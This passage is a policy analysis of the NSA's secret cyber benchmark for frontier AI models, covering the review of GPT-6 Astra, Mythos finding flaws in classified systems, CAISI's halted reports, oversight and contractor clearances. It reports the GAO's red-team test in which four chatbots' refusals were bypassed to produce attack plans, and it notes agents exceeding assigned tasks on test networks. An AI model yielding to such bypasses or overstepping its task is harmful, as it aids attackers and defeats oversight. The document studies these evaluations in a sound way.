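This protection limits only section 3 and leaves the government's other powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the directive that led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), filed in a lawsuit to obtain the framework's text, the government had never used this authority to control access to a model before. A company that declines the voluntary review knows that officials may have other ways to stop a release.

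Developers can decline to join the program but can't opt out of being labelled, according to Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank. In practice the NSA would need a developer's help to test an unreleased model. It could test a released one as an ordinary customer, though the model's safeguards might then hide some of what it can do.

Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help government agencies and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber-defence tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The label is therefore not only a warning, since the same skill that makes a model dangerous to these organisations also makes it useful for defending them.

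### What officials told the companies

Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the finished but unpublished framework on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Uninvited companies did not learn the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

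Most of what is public about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining either condition. This is hard to reconcile with the order, which calls for a measured threshold of cyber capability. Perhaps companies use the broad description to decide which models to bring forward, and the classified threshold then determines which of those are covered. Officials may also have wanted to be able to include a model that scores low on the benchmark but worries them for other reasons.

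During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. These precautions matter because a federal system holding several companies' best models would be an attractive target for spies. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar point about collecting sensitive model details and threat data in one place.

Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they plan to release. This makes the NSA less likely to test a model weaker than the final product, but leaves the developer less time to fix anything the NSA finds.

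The framework excludes open-weight models, though officials told the companies they were considering whether to include them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. There is a good argument for including them. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards, so a review before release may be the last chance to prevent harm. The NSA can test these models after release without anyone's permission, but by then attackers can download them too.

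Foreign developers may also decline to participate. Ropes & Gray points out that giving a model to an American signals-intelligence agency could cause trouble for a company in its home country. The benchmark is therefore likely to cover most of the leading American closed models but miss much of the rest of the market.

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August that "we want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He said the agency was talking to the main developers but did not name them. His remarks did not establish that the review programme was fully running. "Access" could mean, for example, using a company's online service, installing a model on a government computer or using it to look for weaknesses in classified networks. Only some of these would let the NSA test a model properly before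 its release.

### GPT-6 Astra's path through the review

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best public example of a model that went through the process. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI assigned that rating under its own safety rules, so it does not show whether the NSA considers Astra a covered frontier model.

In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for voluntary review. "But we of course did it," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The table compares what is publicly known about each step with what remains secret or undisclosed.

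| Step | What is public | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI submits the model | Altman says the company did so | The date, the version, and whether it had safeguards |
| The NSA runs its benchmark | The order requires a benchmark and makes it secret | Whether the NSA used it on Astra, and the score |
| The NSA's director decides whether Astra is covered | Who decides, and whom the director must consult | The threshold and the decision |
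| Officials examine the model | They may have it for up to 30 days; Altman called the process "productive" | How long they had it, who tested it and what they found |
| OpenAI and the government choose trusted partners | The order calls for a joint choice | The criteria, and whether officials rejected anyone |
| OpenAI releases the model | The order does not require permission | Whether OpenAI changed anything because of the review |

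The only confirmed facts are that OpenAI submitted the model and officials reviewed it. Altman's word "productive" could mean that the NSA found serious problems and OpenAI fixed them, or that the meetings went smoothly. CBS News reported that neither side has to publish the results or even say that a review took place.

GPT-5.6 is an earlier example of how partners can be chosen. In late June, before the framework was ready, OpenAI delayed the model's public launch at the government's request. It first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the government, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Information, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. OpenAI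 released the model to the public on 9 July.

That sounds more like a veto than the joint selection described in the order. The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also warned OpenAI not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. In this account, the NSA has no part in choosing the customers. Altman said publicly that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", and OpenAI said the arrangement should not become permanent. Officials may have followed a different procedure for Astra.

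By November, intelligence officials had a larger role in AI policy overall. The Associated Press reported that Trump had put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Officials had also asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Neither change altered the order's text, so the NSA's director still makes the formal decision about covered models.

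### Why the benchmark is secret

Protect Democracy points out that the order makes only the benchmarking process secret, not the framework around it. There are good reasons to keep at least part of a cyber benchmark secret, and they differ from the reasons for secrecy in nuclear testing.

Realistic hacking tasks use real software with real flaws. If a flaw is old, people have probably written about it online, and a model may find it because the explanation was in its training data. The tester then can't tell whether the model is showing skill or memory. Unpublished flaws avoid this problem, but a list of them would show criminals and foreign spies where to attack. The NSA could report each flaw to the software's maker and wait for a repair, but the task would then gradually become less useful as a test.

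A benchmark could also reveal the NSA's own methods. If testers compared a model's attack with the agency's best technique, the scoring guide would have to describe that technique. Tasks based on a foreign military network would show what the agency knows about it. Even the threshold could suggest what kind of attack the NSA believes American defences can't stop. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it.

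The NSA hasn't said what its benchmark contains, so these reasons for secrecy don't describe the test itself. An announcement on 2 December showed that they are realistic. The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office confirmed that American AI companies had made discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. The agencies did not identify the affected systems but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

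In this case, a detailed account of what the models had done could have helped people attack those systems. The agencies published the general conclusion and some advice instead. The NSA told government agencies to isolate and monitor vulnerable systems they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The companies made the discoveries and brought them to the government, which shows that the NSA isn't the only body able to find such dangers.

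The case for secrecy is strongest for unpatched flaws and the agency's own tools, and weaker for old tasks whose flaws everyone has fixed and for a general description of the threshold. For example, the NSA could say that the threshold is the ability to take over a defended company network without human help. Developers would then have a rough idea of whether their models were covered, and the description would reveal little about any particular network. Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and that the public has had no chance to comment on the criteria.

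### Mythos and the classified systems

At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia described an exercise with Anthropic's Mythos model. He said the model had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems", and gave General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, as his source.

An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a more cautious account, saying that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

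A vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker might be able to use, but to break in, the attacker also has to reach the faulty program, make the attack work reliably and get past any other defences. For example, an out-of-date program on a computer with no outside connection is a real vulnerability, but a foreign hacker may have no way to reach it. The official's account also leaves open whether Mythos could have exploited the flaws with more time, which would be more worrying.

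Neither account covers how many flaws the model found, how serious they were or what help it had. If testers gave Mythos the systems' source code or a working password, its task was much easier than an outsider's would be. The official's version deserves more weight than Warner's because it distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them, but it comes from a single anonymous source.

The exercise was part of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic worked with technology companies and other organisations to secure critical software. It was not a test under Executive Order 14409 and had a different purpose. A security exercise succeeds if the testers find and repair holes, but the repairs give the next model a harder target, so its score can't be compared with the first model's. A benchmark needs to give every model the same tasks. The NSA could turn an exercise like this into a benchmark by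 keeping an unrepaired copy of the network on isolated computers. It could hardly let outsiders see that copy while any real system still had the same flaws.

When the government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, more than 100 cyber-security experts and executives objected in a letter. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". If they are right, testing only Anthropic's models would miss much of the danger.

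Running capable agents on sensitive networks carries its own risk, because an agent may go beyond its assigned task. In guidance published in October, NIST, the NSA and CISA tell testers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance recommends strict limits on network access, single-use computers for testing, and ways to stop an agent quickly. On a classified network, a mistake could damage the systems the test was meant to protect.

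### What the British institute measures in the open

UK AISI publishes results from tests in which models attack simulated networks. For such tests, engineers build a network that resembles a company's and plant weaknesses in it. They give the model a goal, such as reaching a protected database, and record how far it gets. Because they built the network, they know the correct answer without using state secrets. They can also run every model under the same conditions and repeat each attempt.

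Counting the steps a model completes gives an earlier warning than counting complete attacks. If an attack takes 20 steps, a model that averages six and a successor that averages 13 may both fail every time. A test that recorded only success or failure would not show that the successor is closer to succeeding.

Repeated attempts also raise a model's chance of success. If a model has a chance p of completing an attack on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A real attacker may not get ten attempts, because a failed one can alert the defenders. A simulated network without active defenders leaves out that risk, so its results may exaggerate the danger to well-protected organisations.

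Published tests can therefore show whether models are getting better at long attacks, how they compare, and how much more they achieve with extra time or computing power. Open research can also measure how much a model helps people, as RAND's cyber trial for UK AISI did.

The NSA's likely contribution is to test how a model would do against a particular classified network or a flaw known only to an intelligence agency, which open tests can't show. Its tests would be most valuable if they ranked models differently from the open ones, or showed that a model with a modest public score was very good at attacking an important system. If the rankings were nearly the same, the government could rely on open tests for most models and save its secret tasks for the few near the threshold. Neither government has published such a comparison.

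### One agency sets the threshold and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Iris Liu, who wrote the analysis, argues that no outsider with the right technical expertise can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) act as independent assessors.

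The NSA is likely to make mistakes even if it is careful. Suppose its benchmark has 200 independent tasks, the threshold is 60%, and a model succeeds at 58%. The standard error, a measure of how much luck affects a score, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. Here it is about 3.5 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be between 51% and 65%. The NSA might leave the model uncovered when a slightly different set of tasks would have put it above the threshold. With 2,000 tasks, the range would shrink to roughly 56% to 60%, but realistic hacking tasks are expensive to build.

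Problems with the tasks could do more damage. A task might be impossible because of a faulty setup, or a model might lack a tool that any real attacker would have. Independent testers often find such errors by repeating a test. A developer can also spot them in its model's transcripts, if officials share the transcripts. Without either check, the NSA would have to find the errors itself.

The agency had also begun using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. A presidential memorandum signed three days after the order directs the national-security agencies to make the best models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants a model for its own hackers may have a reason to set a low threshold, because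 developers are asked for early access to covered models. It may also be less willing to tell a developer about a flaw it would like to exploit. There is no public evidence that the NSA has acted on either motive, but outsiders would have no way to tell if it had.

The order partly addresses this by requiring the director to consult officials from outside the NSA, and Axios reports that several parts of the administration take part in the reviews. The label also has limited legal consequences, since a developer can still decline to hand over its model. The NSA knows more about breaking into computers than almost anyone else, so an outside assessor might slow the process without adding much expertise.

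Officials have said little in public to strengthen these arguments. The White House did not respond to CBS News' repeated requests for comment on the framework. Kosiba's promise that people would "double-, triple-check" what the models produce was about obeying surveillance law when the NSA uses AI, not about checking the benchmark.

Consultation is also a weak safeguard against technical errors. The science adviser can question a conclusion but probably won't rerun 200 hacking tasks to check the score. A company that believes the NSA has misjudged its model can't use the order to challenge the decision in court, because under section 5 the order creates no enforceable rights against the government.

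## What happens to the results and who can check them

Suppose a classified test finds that a new model can break into a common office router through an unfixed flaw. The people who could act on this, such as the model's engineers and the organisations that use the router, mostly work outside the classified system. Officials have to decide how much of the finding to share with each of them.

### Who learns what

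The developer's cleared staff can learn the most about the results. They can read the task, the model's attempts and the score if officials agree that they need to. Hickok presumes that companies in the NSA's review will learn how their own models did, but the June executive order leaves that decision to officials. Engineers without clearances, who would have to retrain the model or adjust its filters, can receive only a general description of the findings, for example that the model helps too readily with attacks on network equipment. NNSA's list of nuclear warning signs is the best-documented example of such a description.

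Other agencies may already know the results, because their specialists can join tests through the TRAINS group. The order also creates a clearinghouse where AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure work together to find and patch software flaws, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). A hospital could learn there about a flaw in its router and update the router without learning which model found the flaw.

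It is less clear whether allied governments receive the results. CAISI and UK AISI have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but neither government has said whether Britain also receives the NSA's results. It is also unclear whether a company that submits a model to the US review may give it to a foreign government. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, lists this among the points left open while the framework is unpublished. The United States and Britain could legally share nuclear findings under a 1958 agreement on exchanging weapons information, but there is no public sign that they have used it for AI tests.

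Hickok notes that the order does not require officials to send Congress even an unclassified summary of the results. Members can ask for a classified briefing, but they first have to know what to ask about.

A court can review only what a lawsuit brings before it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing for the framework's text, received 132 pages from the White House science office in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance. The visible parts showed that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions, but little else. A judge in such a case can read the hidden passages in private, but judges usually defer to officials about what is secret.

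Customers and the public depend on what the developer publishes in a system card or launch announcement. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions NNSA's tests but gives no results. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June, it wrote that "we previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government, and that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. The passage, which appears in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, does not explain why officials wanted a slower launch.

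British findings reach the public more often than American ones. Transformer reports that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, or the companies may have agreed not to publish what it found.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

Until June 2026, CAISI published some of its own assessments of models, so the public had a source other than the companies. Within days of the executive order, a group of officials that included the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Journal's unnamed sources said the halt would last while officials implemented the executive order. A White House spokeswoman gave no further reason and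 said the whole administration was working closely together.

A short pause for that purpose would make sense. If CAISI had published a reassuring report on a model just as the NSA was deciding it was dangerous, the conflicting findings would have confused people and might have hinted at what the secret tasks covered. But officials had finished the framework by early August and did not lift the halt then.

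Some officials were upset with Cairncross. They thought the order had set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, and some saw the halt as an attempt by him and his allies to get more say over testing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, spoke to the administration about preserving CAISI's power and publicly called for it to get more money and responsibilities. The Hindustan Times story adds that White House officials had already made CAISI take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that the section on AI threats in the June national-security memorandum mentions security officials but not CAISI.

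In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The reports still had not resumed on 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. CAISI still tests models internally and publishes about methods, as with DualChem and NIST's draft guidance on uplift, but neither of these is a government assessment of a particular model.

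Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the centre's informal link to the White House could lead officials to alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence. Outsiders cannot tell which is happening while the reports remain unpublished.

### The case against the hidden framework and the case for secrecy

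The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because companies have seen the government force Anthropic's newest models offline. It adds that because the rules are secret, officials could give one political party early access to a new model and refuse the other, or hold back one company's release while approving its rival's. The think tank has no evidence that either has happened. Adam Conner wrote both its piece and the Lawfare article, so the two represent one critic's view.

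Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which wrote to the White House asking for the framework, told CBS News that the public "has a right to know what the government's interpretation of the law is". His complaint is more about the law than about testing, and it is hard to see how a foreign hacker would benefit from reading a legal interpretation.

The most practical criticism is in De Mooy's (2026) Tech Policy Press essay, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. She accepts that it is reasonable to review powerful models before release and that some technical detail should stay classified. But she argues that a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review it. She also wants reviews to end by default when the time runs out, unless officials name a legal power that lets them continue. Officials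 would choose from five possible outcomes, ranging from "proceed" to restriction under a named law, and give written reasons. A developer that disagreed could appeal to another government authority. When she wrote, roughly 100 organisations had early access to models, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

There is a better reason for secrecy than officials have given in public. A published test is likely to end up in developers' training data. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on the familiar questions without getting better at the subject. A government that published its questions would soon have to write new ones, and few people can do that in weapons fields.

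Results can also help attackers. If a report shows that one kind of jailbreak works, every user can learn which kind to try. If it shows that one model is much better than the rest at breaking into power stations, a foreign spy agency can learn whose weights to steal. A car crash rating doesn't help anyone cause a crash, so critics make a weak comparison here when they liken AI testing to drug approvals or crash tests, whose results governments publish.

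These are good reasons to hide questions, transcripts and unrepaired weaknesses, but not the rules on who submits a model, how long the review lasts and how a company can object. De Mooy points out that export controls have worked this way for decades. The government publishes a threshold, such as the key length of an encryption product, and keeps its assessment methods classified. For AI, the threshold might be an amount of computing used in training, such as the 10²⁶ operations in an earlier federal rule. She admits that developers can get round such a threshold, because more efficient methods and later fine-tuning can make a model more capable without crossing it. Most companies would still know whether to expect a review, and the government would then use the secret test to judge how dangerous the model was.

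### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave little public explanation for the directive of 12 June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models were offline for 19 days, by De Mooy's count. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes the government's national-security concerns as "vaguely specified".

The NSA's classified benchmark almost certainly played no part in the directive, which came seven weeks before the deadline for building the benchmark. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau acted "apparently" because another company had tipped it off about a loophole. The loophole might have let foreign adversaries get around Anthropic's restrictions on the models' ability to identify software vulnerabilities.

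Transformer says that CAISI "seems to have tested" the model days before it went offline, and that the centre's head at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But these evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, which Transformer says came out of a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

So government testers had probably examined the model, but the public evidence points to a company's tip and a political argument as the causes. However, Senator Warner had described the intelligence agencies' exercise with Mythos at a hearing the day before the directive. Neither account links the two events, but officials who knew the exercise's results might well have taken the tip more seriously.

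Even a finished benchmark could not have shown whether the tip was right, because the benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking and the tip was about how easily a user could get past the safeguards. To check the tip, testers would have had to reproduce the trick on the public version of Fable 5 and see whether it unlocked anything that other models on sale refused to give. If it did, officials could have announced that they had confirmed a serious weakness, without describing it.

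Because they gave no such explanation, people speculated about the motive. Some suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon, but the administration's allies deny this. The Center for American Progress, despite its criticism, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Customers could not tell whether the action was punitive or legitimate. De Mooy writes that they discovered without warning that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier, with no published criteria for restoring it.

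### What the Government Accountability Office tested

A useful comparison is the public report that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) released on 18 November on how people could misuse popular AI tools. The GAO audits federal agencies for Congress and does not usually test commercial products, but Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked it to investigate.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, investigators used survey and web-traffic data to choose the four, then randomly split them between two scenarios, two per scenario. One was a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The investigators posed as ordinary users, and the companies did not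 know about the tests.

All four chatbots at first refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques, and each chatbot produced usable information in less than 12 hours. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh of GAO says in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a bomb squad commander confirmed the explosives would detonate. GAO judged the plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that they also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and the wrong date for an event.

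GAO withheld the prompts, the bypass techniques and the instructions themselves, and did not reveal which chatbot had produced which plan. Walsh said there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the findings.

Anthropic objected that GAO could not measure uplift because it had no comparison group working without a chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The objection is strong because GAO says the chatbots put existing information together in hours "rather than weeks or months", but it never timed anyone doing the job with a search engine. GAO told Anthropic that measuring a speed advantage was outside its scope. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. The investigators had drawn on outside sources and their own experience.

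GAO gave each chatbot one trial in one scenario and agreed that this was too few for statistical significance or for ranking the products. A single success proves that success was possible, which was GAO's main point. It is very weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed, because even a 5% success rate would produce a success in one trial out of 20.

GAO's tests needed no classified data or special access to the models. They show how much a government body can tell the public about a dangerous test. GAO withheld the same kinds of material that the NSA would want to withhold, but it published the scenarios, how it chose the products, the main limits of the work and the companies' replies, so readers who distrust the conclusion can at least see where it is weak.

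### What secrecy costs the science

A scientist who doubts a result normally repeats the experiment. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), whose biography credits him with establishing CAISI, argues that safety benchmarks should be public and interpretable so that outsiders can check them. He contrasts the alarming news of AI systems that hacked outside companies during tests with an OpenAI system's new mathematical results, whose proofs other people could check.

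Nobody outside a classified test can repeat it. Partial secrecy also makes results harder to reproduce, as GAO's work shows. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic asked GAO for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results". OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and said that the model generally refused more of them or gave safer alternatives. GAO's report did not independently verify that claim. A developer may have its own record of a test run on its public service, but when a test runs on a classified government computer, the developer has only what officials give it.

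Mistakes in the answer key are also harder to find when the test is secret. If the key is wrong on 10 of 200 questions, a model that answers every question correctly would score 95%, while one that shares the key-writers' mistakes could score 100%. With a public test, a researcher would eventually notice the errors. Only people with access to a secret key can correct it, and they may share its writers' mistakes because they learned from the same colleagues.

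Outsiders also don't know how often the NSA's label marks a harmless model as dangerous or clears a dangerous one. Both rates are hard to measure even for the NSA, because nobody can wait to see whether an attack happens. But an agency could estimate how reliable its grading is without revealing any test questions.

Suppose two teams of experts separately mark the same 500 answers right or wrong, and each team marks a fraction e of them incorrectly. If their mistakes are independent, exactly one team is wrong on 2e(1 − e) of the answers, and those are the answers they disagree on. If they disagree on 90 of the 500, or 18%, then e is about 10%. The agency could publish this estimated error rate with little risk. The true rate would be higher if the teams tended to make the same mistakes, so the second team should come from a different organisation.

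### Checks that can work in secret

Secrecy does not rule out every outside check, because some of the people who could do the checking have clearances or can get them.

| Check | What it could do | Known use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies | Read secret records and see whether officials followed their own rules | No published review of AI testing |
| Members of Congress and their cleared staff | Read the framework, ask for scores and hear both sides of a dispute | Letters and questions; no published findings |
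| A second laboratory | Repeat the test or mark the answers again | CAISI and UK AISI have both tested some of the same models; no known repeat of a classified test |
| A published summary of method | Let outside scientists judge the design | GAO published one; the NSA has not |

Inspectors general would be good at finding out whether an agency treated two companies differently, or whether someone changed a conclusion after a call from the White House, but most have no staff who could tell whether a hacking task was well designed. De Mooy proposes that an inspector general or Congress be notified if the reviewing agency fails to report as required, and that the review programme expire if the failures continue, unless Congress renews it. Officials have not announced any such measures.

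Congress has the power to demand more, but it seems to have had little success. Several senators have written to the administration to ask for basic information about the framework. Warner's remarks about Mythos show that secret findings do reach some members, but also that word of mouth is unreliable, since an official later gave a much more cautious account. A written report to cleared committee staff could have settled which account was right.

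A second laboratory is the best check on technical mistakes. Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's work on nuclear weapons, so their experts are used to sharing secrets with rivals. NNSA could ask one laboratory to write the questions and the other to answer them without seeing the key. Any disagreement would point to a bad question, a wrong answer or a gap in knowledge. This would take more time from a small group of people and make slow tests slower. If a developer plans to release a model in 30 days, the second laboratory might have time to check only a sample.

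Publishing summaries poses the least risk to secrecy. De Mooy suggests annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, with prompt public notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. None of this would reveal a test question, but because there are only a few leading developers, readers might guess which company a figure referred to. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, has promised an early hearing on AI safety. Her committee could ask for these figures in public and hear the test scores in a closed session.

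## Which tasks private evaluators can take on

The US government owns its three nuclear weapons laboratories, but contractors run them and employ most of the people who work there. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists the operators. Triad National Security, owned by the research non-profit Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M University, runs Los Alamos. The engineering company Bechtel, the University of California and two other firms own the company that runs Livermore, and Honeywell owns the one that runs Sandia. The list, dated 7 July, shows the Livermore contract ending on 30 September 2026, but the National Nuclear Security Administration's own table shows 2031, so the government has probably extended it.

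A weapons designer who grades answers to nuclear questions for NNSA is therefore more likely to work for one of these companies than for the government, and private employment does not bar anyone from classified testing.

These laboratories, however, are federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which get access to government data, staff and buildings that other contractors don't. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, explains that federal limits on pay and hiring mostly don't apply to them, which helps them recruit scientists. The three weapons laboratories spent about $10.7 billion of federal research money in the 2024 financial year. The Energy Department keeps a field office at each one to supervise its daily work.

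Los Alamos had secure buildings, supervision and decades of practice with classified work, but two computer hard drives still went missing there in 2000. Four years later, the laboratory closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student. An AI testing firm that wanted to do similar work would start without Los Alamos's facilities, supervision or experience.

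### Getting a facility clearance

A firm cannot apply for its own facility clearance. Jones explains in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that a government agency or an already cleared company must sponsor the firm and show that it has a real need for access to secrets. An AI evaluator therefore can't get cleared just to be ready for possible work from the NSA. The rule gives agencies a good deal of control over who can check their work, because an evaluator that wants to examine a secret benchmark may need sponsorship from the agency that wrote it.

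The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most applications. It oversees an estimated 90 to 95% of the government's classified contracts, according to GAO. A firm must be organised under US or recognised tribal law, have a record of integrity, and have clearances for its senior manager, its security officer and the official who watches for insider threats. Normally, only US citizens can get a clearance, which is a problem for AI firms that recruit researchers worldwide.

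There is no fee, but firms must pay to meet the security rules, and a firm that wants to keep classified material on its own premises needs separate approval. The Information Security Oversight Office (2026), which supervises the classification system, describes a pilot programme that lets small defence contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's shared systems. A small AI evaluator could rent a secure system in the same way, which may reduce its costs.

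The length of the process is less certain. In 2022 DCSA gave an average of 155 days for firms with no foreign-ownership concerns and about 265 days for the rest, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2022). DCSA now says it is "unable to provide a timeline". Many applicants delay their own clearance by submitting faulty packages. The agency receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them because something is missing or incomplete, Jones reports. It issued 1,132 facility clearances in the 2025 financial year. Even at the 155-day average, a firm that applied when a developer submitted a new model would not be cleared until after the 30-day review had ended.

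### Foreign owners and nuclear secrets

Foreign ownership can slow or block an application. The eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* defines a US firm as under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work. The power can be indirect, and it can come from a contract as well as shares.

The remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has. In examples from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a firm needs only a board resolution when a British investor holds 10% of its voting stock and has no say over the board. When a Danish company holds 25% and has the right to a board seat, the firm needs a security control agreement, which doesn't limit what it may see. If foreigners effectively own or control the firm, it may need a special security agreement, which limits the information it may see.

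That limit matters most for nuclear tests. DCSA lists Restricted Data, along with Top Secret material, as "proscribed information". A foreign-controlled firm may get access to such information only if the agency concerned finds that access serves the national interest, according to the U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*. Such a firm could therefore have a facility clearance and still be unable to read the answer key to a nuclear test.

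White & Case's *FOCI Update*, a 2023 law-firm alert, says that cases involving foreign ownership generally took more than a year. That is longer than DCSA's average, perhaps because the firm's clients have more complicated cases. The alert adds that DCSA looks at the investors behind venture capital funds, which finance many young AI companies.

Non-profits have no shareholders, but they can have foreign customers. Applicants must describe their foreign contracts, and Jones says that packages are often returned when these descriptions are vague. An American evaluator that also works for the European Commission or UK AISI would have to explain that work. Neither customer is likely to worry the Pentagon, but the evaluator may have to show that the customer can't influence its classified testing.

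Even a wholly American firm must follow further rules to access Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) has a supplement on Restricted Data and a separate section on critical nuclear weapon design information, which covers how the weapons work. The Energy Department has its own clearances for people in the weapons complex. The higher one, Q, requires a background investigation like the one for Top Secret. A firm that the Pentagon has cleared for cyber work would therefore have to meet more requirements before it could run nuclear tests of AI models.

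### What the law reserves for officials

Some work must stay with federal employees even if a contractor has every clearance. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines a function as inherently governmental if it is so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees have to perform it. The definition covers using discretion to apply government authority and making value judgements in decisions for the government. It normally doesn't cover gathering information for officials or giving them advice.

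A contractor could do nearly all the work behind the NSA director's decision that a model is a covered frontier model, because running tests is gathering information and recommending a threshold is giving advice. The contractor could not make the decision itself, because doing so exercises government authority.

The government already divides nuclear work between contractors and officials. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories, who are contractors' employees, give their written judgement on whether the country's nuclear weapons are safe and reliable. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense then report to the president. If private employees can make that technical judgement, it is hard to argue that only civil servants can grade an AI model's answers.

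The division is less clear when a score leads directly to a decision. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a contractor reports 61%. If the NSA's director always follows the score, the contractor has in effect made the decision. In 2011 the White House's procurement office told agencies to guard against this by keeping enough skilled staff of their own to oversee contractors and question their advice. An agency can therefore contract out most of the labour of AI testing, but it needs its own staff who can read the transcripts and mark some of the answers again.

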